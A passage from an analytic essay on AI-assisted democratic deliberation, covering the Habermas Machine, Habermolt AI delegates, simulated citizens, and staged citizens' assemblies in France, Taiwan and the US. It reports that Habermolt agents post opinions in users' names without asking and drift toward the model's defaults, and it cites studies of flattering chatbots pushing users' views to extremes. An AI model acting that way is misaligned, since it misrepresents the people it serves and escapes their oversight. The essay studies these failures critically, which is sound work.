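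The result was a declaration of 27 statements, most of which won more than 80 per cent agreement. One is that the law should apply equally to everyone. Another, adapted from Martin Luther King, is that people should judge one another by character and not by skin colour. It was the only statement that no district opposed. At the unveiling, a woman in the audience called such claims "feel-good" and asked where the same people would stand on gun control, immigration and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Rasmussen replied that participants had been shocked by how much they agreed on, which doesn't answer her question. Americans can all believe in equality before the law and still disagree bitterly about what it requires. The statements are nearly as bland as Tessler and colleagues feared, though that may be due as much to the topic as to the technology.

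A statement needed the approval of representatives from two-thirds of the districts (290) to enter the declaration. This rule is another way of merging votes in layers. If three of five representatives were enough to carry a district, 870 of 2,175 people, or 40 per cent, could have put a statement in the declaration. That possibility hardly mattered where agreement was above 80 per cent, but it might have mattered on gun control.

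By Fishkin's standard, We the People did well on equality but no better than an opinion poll on participation, since it involved about one in 108,000 American adults. It came closer to deliberation than the AI-led interviews with Claude users because participants read and answered one another's views, though they had no balanced briefing.

### A policy in two weeks

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) took on more divisive topics. They used the same process to develop rules for how AI assistants should handle each of three subjects: medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts.

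First, 200 to 300 Americans read about the issue on Remesh, a commercial discussion platform, wrote answers to open questions and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so software estimated the missing votes. It then ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, so that a large group's support could not push up an answer that a smaller group disliked. GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into draft rules, and the organisers chose which to keep. Experts revised the draft, a second sample of the public commented on it, and a third sample of about 1,000 people read arguments for and against the final version before voting on it.

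Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. Support for the final rules was impressive for a subject as divisive as vaccines, at between 75 and 81 per cent. It was at least 70 per cent in every group the researchers checked, including both main parties' voters.

It is less clear how much of the policy came from the public. Roughly two-thirds of the participants joined only for the final vote, after the wording was settled. The organisers picked the clauses by hand and found the experts through their own contacts. Voters could accept or reject the rules but had no alternative to compare them with. The result shows that the rules were acceptable, but another set might have been just as popular. At $12 to $15 an hour, a budget of about $10,000 can't have paid for much more than half an hour of each person's time.

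But Konya and colleagues included steps that the Habermas Machine lacks, such as background reading and expert review. They also asked a fresh sample of people to judge the result. A developer could add that last step to any AI mediator to test whether a statement appeals to people who didn't help write it.

### People who never address one another

All these systems keep participants apart to some extent, and the Habermas Machine keeps them apart completely. If Ben writes that 16-year-olds know too little about politics, Amina may have a good reply, but he will read it only if the model includes it in the statement. He can't ask her what she means, and she won't find out whether she persuaded him.

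With the private method, nobody has to perform in front of the group or worry about looking foolish, and a confident speaker can't use up the time. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that often come from talking face to face. A neighbourhood that agrees in writing to accept a hostel for homeless people may need that trust once building work starts.

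The experiments can't show whether the trade-off is worthwhile, because they never compared AI mediation with a conversation. In the trial without mediation, people rated each other's written opinions but couldn't reply, so the comparison shows that mediation reduces disagreement more than reading does. A group of five who had talked for an hour, with or without a moderator, might have converged as much or more.

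Other critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that the machine is wrongly named after Habermas, who didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) go further and oppose treating deliberation as a problem for technology to solve. They worry that this takes the politics out of political questions.

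Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can include a clear account of what people disagree about, which a council could then put to a vote. That is a good use for the system, but the design doesn't particularly encourage it. The machine picks the drafts it predicts people will rank highest, so an honest description of a conflict will win only if the group prefers it to a pleasant compromise.

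AI could also prepare people for a conversation instead of replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them organise their thoughts without steering them towards a conclusion. Others reflected on their own or not at all. The chatbot groups scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which covers criteria such as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counter-arguments. The typical discussion after using the chatbot scored higher than about 62 per cent of those with no preparation, and the gain was largest where people disagreed.

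The improvement is modest, but it comes from an exchange in which Amina can answer Ben directly. The groups had only three members on average, so a large exercise would still need a way to combine the conclusions of thousands of groups.

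## Do people still take part as equals when AI speaks for them?

An AI mediator can only combine the opinions of people who agree to use one, and some people would rather not. To measure this reluctance for the German study *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 adults in February 2025, drawn from an online panel with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, chosen at random from a list of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the tasks, also chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by human moderators. After each description, respondents rated their interest in joining such a session from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about how fair and useful they expected it to be.

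Giving a task to AI lowered interest by 0.3 points on average. The share of ratings above the midpoint fell from 47.4 to 40.0 per cent, so an organiser who switched to AI might lose about one in six of the people who had been interested. The share that expected a good discussion fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers asked 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run session to explain why. Of these, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted the answers, which some of the respondents would presumably not have liked.)

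People particularly disliked having AI summarise contributions, map arguments and combine opinions, which is most of what an AI mediator does. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that people minded AI fact-checking much less, although language models are known for getting facts wrong.

Nobody in the German study used an AI system, and trying one might change some respondents' minds. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's slightly more often than not. But they had already agreed to take part, and people who decline an invitation don't get that experience. The German study's design may also exaggerate the effect, because respondents could compare AI and human versions, while a real invitation would describe only one.

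### Who stays away?

Income and education made no clear difference to people's interest in joining, whether a human or an AI ran the session. People who followed politics or enjoyed thinking hard were more interested in both kinds of session. Interest dropped when an AI was in charge, and the size of the drop depended on what people thought of AI. It grew by 0.13 for each additional point on the study's scale of perceived AI risks. If other attitudes were average, someone two points more worried than average would show a drop of about 0.56, and someone two points less worried would show almost none (0.04). The drop was also smaller among people who thought an AI could have a personality or a sense of morals.

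This pattern is especially awkward for consultations about AI, because the people who stay away disagree with the participants about AI itself. Suppose a company invites an evenly divided public to an AI-run consultation on chatbot rules. If 10 per cent of the people who are relaxed about AI accept and 8 per cent of the worried ones do, the group will be 56 per cent relaxed and 44 per cent worried. The company could ask participants how worried they were and use a separate random survey to reweight their answers. That would correct the totals but wouldn't bring the missing people's arguments into the discussion. Offering a version with human moderators might bring in some of those arguments.

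AI can also bring in people whom ordinary consultations exclude. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, a European project that uses language models to simplify official documents for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. One sentence gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, boys born there could expect to live 77 years and girls 81. The project found that between 92 and 96 per cent of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed some simplifying for these readers.

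Sharoff also suggests using AI to turn personal stories into the structured arguments that officials expect. This is riskier than simplifying a document. A migrant who reads a simpler briefing still writes her own answer, but if software rewrites that answer in official language, she may not be able to tell whether its meaning has changed.

### Does the software represent everyone equally well?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI summaries served people who thought they held a minority view worse than everyone else. It measured the gap with a scoring model trained on people's ratings of how well summaries captured their views. For opinions on tariffs, the gap was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale, which is a lot for a summary that is supposed to serve everyone. For opinions on how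 AI is changing life, the gap was only about 0.02.

The researchers then looked for a different kind of minority, people whose reasoning was unusual even if their conclusion wasn't. One supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. The summaries represented these people worse too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, compared with only 0.001 to 0.002 for people picked at random. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Unlike someone who feels outnumbered, a person with an unusual argument often doesn't realise it is unusual and so has no reason to check whether a summary mentions it.

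An AI mediator that holds a simulated election must also predict how each person would vote. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this kind of prediction on 267 Brazilians who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. Six language models, all now old, learned from half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for everyone else. The political comparison used equal numbers from each side, so that gap wasn't just a result of more liberals taking part.

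Unequal accuracy works much like unequal votes. In a choice between two options, a prediction that is right with probability a adds, on average,

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

votes to the side the person actually supports. If a model is right about graduates 77 per cent of the time and about other people 70 per cent of the time (invented figures), a graduate's predicted vote is worth 0.54 of a real one and a non-graduate's is worth 0.40. The software counts every predicted vote equally, but non-graduates have only about three-quarters as much influence.

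A high accuracy score can be misleading. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's answers with those of their "digital twins", language models given detailed information about each person. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the comparison covered 19 studies and 1,784 participants. The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Both figures can be true because people often agree. If 80 per cent of the public opposes a proposal, twins that always oppose it will be right 80 per cent of the time without ever identifying a supporter. A model given only people's demographics was as accurate as the twins, although its answers correlated less with people's actual answers. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and better for people with high incomes,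 more education and moderate views.

The Habermas Machine's designers have proposed showing participants how the software predicts they will vote and letting them correct it. The software could also ask a participant a question when its prediction of her preference was uncertain. Both would help, but checking takes time. If the machine drafts 32 statements of about 126 words each, checking her whole predicted ranking would mean reading about 4,000 words. That would take about 17 minutes, longer than the whole process takes now. Showing her only the top and bottom drafts in that ranking would be more realistic. She would also have to be interested enough to check them, and the best evidence on whether people do comes from a system that relies much more heavily on participants' checking.

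### How does Habermolt work?

*Habermolt* describes a public website, launched by researchers from several AI safety and cooperation groups and MIT, where AI delegates deliberate for their users. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on what the user thinks. The user then sets how often the agent looks for open discussions, called its "heartbeat". If the agent judges that its notes cover the topic well enough, it joins and writes an opinion in the user's name without asking the user. Users can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about the topic before joining.

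Each agent can read all the opinions in a discussion and propose a statement for the group if an important position seems to be missing. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, determines the winner. Discussions have no rounds or deadline. When an agent adds a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking, and the other agents can move it up or down when they next run. Users can edit or withdraw anything at any time. Once a week they get an email about one recent contribution, picked by another model as the most likely to misrepresent them.

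By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. These numbers are small, but the design removes the time limit on deliberation. If a citizen gave an agent one half-hour interview a year, the agent could join discussions of all of the roughly 2,500 bills before Congress, using about 0.7 seconds of her time per bill. But half an hour of conversation may not be enough to establish what she thinks about all of them.

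Early results suggest that people don't take part as equals when AI speaks for them. Researchers scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes on a user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Most likely, agents that lacked information about their users filled the gaps with the underlying model's typical responses. However, only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and users who sit through an extra interview may already hold more distinctive views.

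Users rarely checked what their agents said for them. Of 91 people whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but the similarity scores make it doubtful that their agents always represented them accurately. A correction also changes only what the agent does next. If an agent has misstated its user's view in ten discussions, the user has to find and fix each one, so the more the agent does, the more work it takes to correct its mistakes.

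*Habermolt* also compared the site's method with nine other ways of producing a group statement. The site's method came out as the most representative, but its winning statements were vague. Two language-model judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, while a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The researchers conclude that representative statements tend to be less useful. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judges read each agent's notes and decided which statement would suit it better, and nobody asked the users. The judges also disagreed widely, with one preferring the specific statement to a plain summary in 26 per cent of cases and the other in 87 per cent.

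### Simulated citizens

Some researchers have tried leaving people out altogether. If a language model can play a 62-year-old farmer or a young nurse, a government could have hundreds of such characters debate a policy before consulting anyone. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this in September with 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared their answers to eight policy questions with those of real survey respondents.

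On average, the characters' answers were 29 percentage points away from those of the real group they were supposed to represent. They also agreed with one another far more than real respondents did. For example, all of them preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported a policy more than another, the characters got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. Writing each character a life story instead of listing its demographics did not change the average error.

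The researchers then put the characters into groups of six for three rounds of debate. The transcripts looked like good deliberation, with characters answering one another respectfully and between 35 and 50 per cent of them changing sides. But when the researchers reran the same groups and showed each character only its own earlier contributions, the final positions were nearly the same in five of the six models tested. The characters had mostly persuaded themselves, and which way they moved depended more on the model than on anything the others said.

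The hardest test used South Korea's 2017 Deliberative Poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from real people's records in the poll's first survey, including age, occupation and party. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who took a side, with the range across the six models.

| Stage | Real panel | Simulated panels |
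|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of what the real panel recommended. Every model gave the correct result of the real poll when the researchers asked it directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the error. The comparison was demanding, because the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators and the agents had much less to go on. But a government that relied on any of the simulations would have got the wrong answer.

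The agents also gave little weight to their peers. They were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when the argument had no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides. A one-line reminder of their starting position sharply reduced how many changed sides.

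A Habermolt agent represents a real user, who has been interviewed and can correct it, so these failures don't automatically apply to it. But they do suggest that a delegate could keep or change its position without its user reconsidering anything. If the software keeps reminding a delegate of its user's opinion, the delegate will probably stick to that opinion whatever others say. Otherwise, the delegate may drift towards the model's own preferences.

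Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may still help bring out arguments, since the characters gave varied reasons for both sides. The organisers of a Deliberative Poll could run a few hundred such debates to check their briefing materials for gaps. Nobody has tested how well this works either, because the surveys recorded people's opinions but not their reasons.

### Should AI stand in for citizens or only help them?

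Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should augment citizens rather than substitute for them. In their view, deliberation is beneficial because the people involved change their minds, gain some sympathy for their opponents and justify themselves to others who will live under the same rules. An AI agent can't do this on their behalf. An agreement reached without that effort may be accurate, but people will have less reason to feel bound by it.

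They also worry that people who let AI form their opinions will get worse at forming their own. A flattering AI delegate would be hard to spot. In experiments they cite, chatbots that validated people's views made those views more extreme, and people thought the chatbots were unbiased. A user whose delegate returns a more eloquent version of what she already believed may well conclude that it represents her perfectly.

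Habermolt's designers compare having an AI delegate with having no say at all, which is most people's position in most decisions. An agent with an imperfect idea of their views might be better than nothing. Citizens already let members of parliament decide for them, and nobody calls that a threat to their powers of reasoning. But voters choose their members of parliament, who have to defend their decisions in public and can lose their seats, while an AI delegate that nobody checks is not accountable to anyone. Delegating to other people also has a mixed record. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments on liquid democracy, in which citizens can pass their votes to someone they trust. Groups that delegated did worse than both groups in which everyone voted and groups in which the unsure abstained, partly because people found it hard to tell who would make a good delegate.

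The line between helping people and replacing them isn't always clear. Enríquez and colleagues draw it between software that finds agreement among statements people wrote and software that generates the statement itself. By that test, Polis is acceptable and the Habermas Machine is doubtful. This seems too strict, because the Habermas Machine's users write the opinions, criticise the draft and vote on the result. Whether people have read and approved the statement that represents them matters more than who typed it. The safeguards Enríquez and colleagues propose fit this looser test better. People would validate whatever AI writes for them, see several options instead of one, be free to decline the assistance, and meet some deliberate friction that makes them stop and think.

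A test for delegates that requires nothing from the user is easier to pass but proves less. *Habermolt* cites a proposal by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues that an agent is faithful if it leads the group to the same outcome its user would have. This standard is demanding in a group of five, but in a group of a million almost any agent would pass, including one that voted at random, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result.

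Fishkin's definition of participation requires more than resembling the people affected, and an agent that writes opinions from its user's old notes resembles that user at best. A million such agents would therefore represent a million people without making any of them participants. To count as participating, a person should at least know that the decision is being made and approve the position submitted in her name. To count as deliberating, she should also consider the best argument against that position and decide whether to change it.

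These requirements bring back the time limit. The table shows how much time each level of involvement would take for someone who wanted a say on all 2,500 bills. It assumes that the interview takes half an hour, approving a position takes five minutes, and writing an opinion and responding to a group statement takes 15 minutes, as with the Habermas Machine.

| What the person does | Hours a year | What it amounts to |
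|---|---|---|
| Gives one interview and leaves the rest to an agent | 0.5 | Representation |
| Approves or changes the agent's position on each bill | 208 | Participation |
| Writes an opinion and responds to the group's statement on each bill | 625 | Participation and some deliberation |

Even the middle option would take more than five working weeks. It would be more practical for an agent to sort through the bills and bring its user the five she is most likely to care about, with the arguments on both sides. She could study them in an afternoon and speak for herself. She would still depend on the agent to pick the right five, but she could check that choice more easily than 2,500 opinions.

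## Can a large crowd and a small assembly be combined in stages?

Few people could spend 625 hours a year on politics, or even 208, but a consultation can give people different tasks. In a staged design, an open consultation lets anyone raise issues, a random sample deliberates on them, and sometimes the whole public votes on the result. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI summaries let tens of thousands of people take part in such designs while the deliberation stays in small groups.

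In theory, the random sample and a well-attended public vote together satisfy all three principles. The open consultation contributes less than its size suggests, because participants choose themselves and most only post a comment. The combination therefore depends largely on a public vote, which did not follow in the best-known cases.

### France's Great National Debate

In December 2018, after protests over a fuel tax had grown into the Yellow Vest movement, President Emmanuel Macron decided to hold a two-month national debate on taxes, public services, the environment and democracy. Landemore estimates that roughly a million people, about 1.5 per cent of the population, took part directly. Some 500,000 went to about 10,000 local meetings, and at least as many wrote on the government's website. Residents of more than 16,000 municipalities also filled 18,847 books with grievances. Towards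 the end, about 1,400 people chosen by lot joined 21 assemblies: 13 for the regions, seven for the overseas territories and one for young adults.

Two companies used automated text analysis on the online contributions. Three others worked through the emails, the grievance books and the assemblies' reports, and drew the results as "knowledge trees", a method associated with the philosopher Michel Serres. The trunk of each tree showed what people agreed on, the branches competing ideas, and the leaves unusual ones.

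Landemore found many problems with the open stage. Retired people, men and Macron's supporters were over-represented at the local meetings, while the working-class people from the edges of cities who had started the protests were largely missing. She saw the usual people dominate because the meetings had no facilitators and most chairs had appointed themselves. Users of the website couldn't reply to each other. Critics of the government ran their own "True Debate", which attracted about 45,000 people.

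The link between the crowd and the random assemblies was weaker still. On the first night, assembly members watched an hour-long PowerPoint presentation of the provisional results, and Landemore doubts that it influenced them. A public body that specialises in such debates had proposed a more logical sequence, but the government sidelined that body in favour of a more pliable one.

The assemblies had some influence on the president, but there is little sign that the million people in the open stage influenced the assemblies. On the environment, 12 of the 18 assemblies called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. One of the organisers told Landemore that this agreement convinced Macron to set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people spent nine months writing 149 proposals. Pollsters then tested 14 of the main proposals on the public, and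 13 had majority support.

### Taiwan's assembly on AI and false information

Taiwan left several months between its stages. In 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, ran a Polis conversation about AI and held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, which gives the workshop results, lists people's difficulty in recognising AI-generated information as one of three main concerns. That concern became the subject of a Deliberative Poll in March 2024. By then, according to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, scam advertisements with fake videos of celebrities were costing the Taiwanese millions of dollars.

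Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited participants by texting 200,000 random mobile numbers from 111, a number reserved for government messages. Tang recalls that the text asked people how they felt about "this new challenge to information integrity" and what to do about it. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports 1,760 valid replies, less than 1 per cent of the messages sent. The organisers selected people from among these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately through companies and social networks. On the Stanford platform, 447 people met for one afternoon in 44 rooms. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 of them completed the surveys before and after.

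The ministry's figures contradict Tang's statement that the group also mirrored the population in education. About 88 per cent of participants had been to college, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 per cent of Taiwan's workforce. An online event announced by text message will tend to attract such people, who may be better than most at spotting a fake video.

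In a conversation with British officials and consultants, transcribed on archive.tw (2024), Tang said that legislators could trust the result because 85 per cent of a representative group had agreed. But most of that agreement existed before anyone deliberated. The share who thought platforms should take primary responsibility for the integrity of information fell from 88.5 to 85.3 per cent, and the share who thought the same of the government fell from 87.2 to 86.2 per cent. Most people must have agreed with both, so the survey didn't settle whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them.

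Deliberation made a much bigger difference to a proposal that platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content. Support fell from 83.1 to 55.6 per cent after one afternoon's discussion. An ordinary poll would have shown only the initial consensus.

The government acted quickly. On 17 April it met Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which described their existing and upcoming tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content. Meta and OpenAI also tentatively agreed to let a government centre test their models. By 9 May, according to Tang, the assembly's three main suggestions were in a draft anti-fraud law, which later passed with support from several parties.

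It is harder to establish how much of the law came from the assembly. *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan* lists the three measures as labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for victims' losses, and slowing down services that don't comply. The ministry's report has a different list: stronger regulation and standards, better detection by platforms, and better ways of evaluating them. Its survey results cover fines and labels for AI-generated content, but not liability for losses or slowing down services. Those two ideas may have come up in the small groups. If so, somebody had to pick them out of 44 conversations, and the 85 per cent figure doesn't show how many participants supported them.

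### California and Fort Collins

Engaged California, a state programme partly inspired by Tang's work, started after the Palisades fire of early 2025. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes an open phase in which residents posted ideas for the recovery, responded to each other's and voted on priorities. "Tens of thousands" took part, on the order of one person in 1,000 in a state of 39 million. The organisers sorted the contributions into themes, agreements and disagreements, then invited participants to deliberate on the hardest questions. Lukensmeyer does not say how many deliberated.

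Unlike the French and Taiwanese designs, California's invites people from the open phase to deliberate. This lets the same person raise an issue and then discuss it, whereas a fresh lottery would mostly pick people who had never visited the website. But it also carries the self-selection of the open phase into the deliberation. Lukensmeyer reports that residents without reliable internet access were under-represented, despite efforts to reach them by phone and on paper. The information was available in eight languages, but the software didn't translate comments, so a Korean speaker and an Armenian speaker could comment on the same proposal without being able to read each other's views.

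Fort Collins, Colorado, did hold a public vote, though not about AI. The city had argued for years about how to use the 165-acre site of a former football stadium. In the assembly Lukensmeyer describes, 20 residents chosen by lot spent 30 hours on the question, informed by small discussions among other residents around the city. The assembly recommended combining recreation, restored habitat and space for community events. When a group that wanted a single use for the site collected enough signatures to put its plan on the ballot, the council put the assembly's plan on the ballot too.

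The assembly's plan won 67 per cent support and its rival 45 per cent. If everyone voted on both measures, at least 12 per cent of voters must have supported both, since the two figures add up to 112. Lukensmeyer takes the result as a sign that voters trusted the deliberative process, but they may simply have liked a plan that offered something to almost everyone. The vote shows that the assembly's plan was popular, but not whether voters had weighed the assembly's reasons for it.

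### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious staged proposals are global. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for using lotteries to govern AI. The idea became more topical in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that such statements won't stop the AI race, because each lab fears its rivals will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

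They compare the problem to a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after one. In a simple version of the game, a lab should hold back if

(chance that every rival holds back) × (value of a shared slowdown) > (value of racing)

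Suppose a shared slowdown is worth four times as much to the lab as racing, and holding back alone is worth nothing. With one rival, the lab should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. With five rivals who decide independently, it has to think each one is about 76 per cent likely to hold back.

Landemore and Tang conclude that labs and governments need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to check what each lab is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators can do the checking, but if the labs hire them and define what counts as too risky, a competitor has little reason to trust the verdict. A government that is itself in the race is no better a witness. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

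The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a lab or a government believes that winning would give it a lasting advantage, it may prefer to keep racing, and no witness will change its mind. Independence would also be hard to achieve. In an assembly of 500 that matched the world's population, about 86 members would be Chinese and 21 American. Organisers could hardly recruit the Chinese members without Beijing's permission, and Washington might not accept a pace set by a body that was 96 per cent foreign. Members would also depend on the evaluators for information about what was happening inside the labs.

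An assembly on this scale is at least possible. Democracy Without Borders describes a global citizens' assembly on food and climate that has already issued a set of "Calls to Action". A poll would not be a good substitute. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls give only a broad idea of how the public may judge different proposals.

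Connecting such an assembly to everyone else is a separate problem. Tang told a meeting recorded by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that even if organisers invited 10,000 people, most of the world would be left out, so everyone else needs other places to take part and a way to send what they know to the assembly. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had outlined one version, with a core assembly chosen by lot and community assemblies that people organise themselves. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

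Landemore had set out a fuller plan with three tiers a month before the essay with Tang, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots that already reach about a billion people would ask users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft online in groups run by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. The result would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes it would gain moral weight over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

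The plan is partly a response to Landemore's own earlier objection that one assembly plus an online crowd leaves a gap in legitimacy, because a few hundred people deliberate while millions watch or contribute from afar. Assemblies in every country would narrow the gap. But she designed the tiers so that the process could stop early if AI advanced too fast, which would leave the world with the chatbot survey, the tier that involves the least deliberation.

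### Who decides what the assembly hears?

A crowd has influence only if its points reach the people who deliberate, and an assembly can't read everything. The French website collected 1.9 million contributions. If the 1,400 members of the random assemblies had divided these up and spent 30 seconds on each, every member would have needed about 11 hours, most of the day and a half they had. Somebody has to summarise the contributions, and whoever does so has a good deal of power over the outcome.

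In Taiwan the organisers made most of these choices. Participants in the 2023 workshops had also asked whether workers or employers would gain when AI saves labour, but the 2024 assembly didn't discuss this. Tang told the British visitors that delegates to an international summit on democracy had largely agreed to tackle information integrity first, reasoning that societies need it to deal with anything else. The argument is reasonable, but it came from those delegates rather than the crowd.

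The text messages asked people for ideas as well as recruiting them, but the replies probably came too late to change much. Tang dates the messages to March, and seven experts had already met on 6 February to advise on the briefing materials. Tang has also said that participants had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea moved up. That gave them some control over their own suggestions, but the organisers had already written the four topics and the policy options. After the discussions, the ministry condensed the groups' questions for the experts, two from each of the 44 rooms, into ten concerns.

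In Landemore's global plan, the labs' own models would write the summary. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey, and tended to understate the world's moral diversity. She suggests having several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, though she admits that a few labs would still control them all. She and Tang want an assembly that is independent of the labs, but one that relies on the labs' models to summarise what the public said is not fully independent, however carefully organisers choose its members.

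Participants could do some of the filtering themselves. Landemore and her colleagues tried this in a Finnish consultation on off-road traffic law, where randomly chosen participants rated randomly chosen ideas. If each of the million people in the French debate had rated ten contributions, each would have spent about five minutes, and every contribution would have had about five ratings. But the raters would still have been people who had chosen to take part, so Macron's supporters could have pushed the Yellow Vests' ideas down the list. Ratings from a random sample of the public would avoid this.

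Another safeguard is to let citizens check the summaries of their own contributions. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, receives an AI summary of what a citizen said only after the citizen confirms that it is accurate, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*. This protects against misquotation, but someone still has to choose among thousands of accurate summaries. In Fort Collins, a committee of 12 residents did a similar job, deciding which background materials the assembly should receive. An assembly could also have the right to search the original contributions and add topics the summary left out.

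### Can a process satisfy all three principles when its members don't?

The table shows how many people each process involved at each stage.

| Process | Open stage | Deliberating group | Public vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019 | About 1 million | About 1,400, by lot | None |
| Taiwan, 2023–24 | Polis and two workshops | 447, mostly by lot | None |
| Engaged California | Tens of thousands | Invited from the open stage | None |
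| Fort Collins | Local discussions | 20, by lot | Whole city |

France, Taiwan and California fell short of mass participation even when their stages are added together. Only Fort Collins put the question to all its voters, as Ireland did in its abortion referendum. But in Fort Collins, 20 people deliberated for 30 hours, while everyone else could vote without deliberating.

Dividing the work is sometimes fine. A relay team can run 400 metres although no member runs more than 100. But suppose a court let six jurors hear the evidence and asked six others for the verdict. The jury as a whole would have heard the evidence and reached a verdict, but the defendant would still have good reason to complain. Having the first six explain the evidence to the others would help, and letting the others ask them questions would help more.

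Some of Fishkin's principles are easier to divide between stages than others. Political equality describes how a process treats people, so a process can satisfy it by giving everyone an equal chance in the lottery and an equal vote in the referendum. Only some of the benefits of deliberation can be passed on to people who didn't take part. If twenty people work out a better plan for a stadium site, the whole city can enjoy it, but the twenty can't change their neighbours' minds by changing their own. Participation is difficult to divide because Fishkin values it as a sign of consent. A French pensioner who posted a comment about taxes helped to raise the question, but her comment doesn't suggest that she agreed to the answer.

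A staged process can therefore satisfy all three principles in a useful sense if the public votes at the end, after considering the assembly's reasons. A city could send every voter a few pages with the assembly's arguments and its members' doubts. These might take 15 minutes to read, much less time than 30 hours of meetings. But because each voter would still have only one vote among thousands, they would have little reason to read them.
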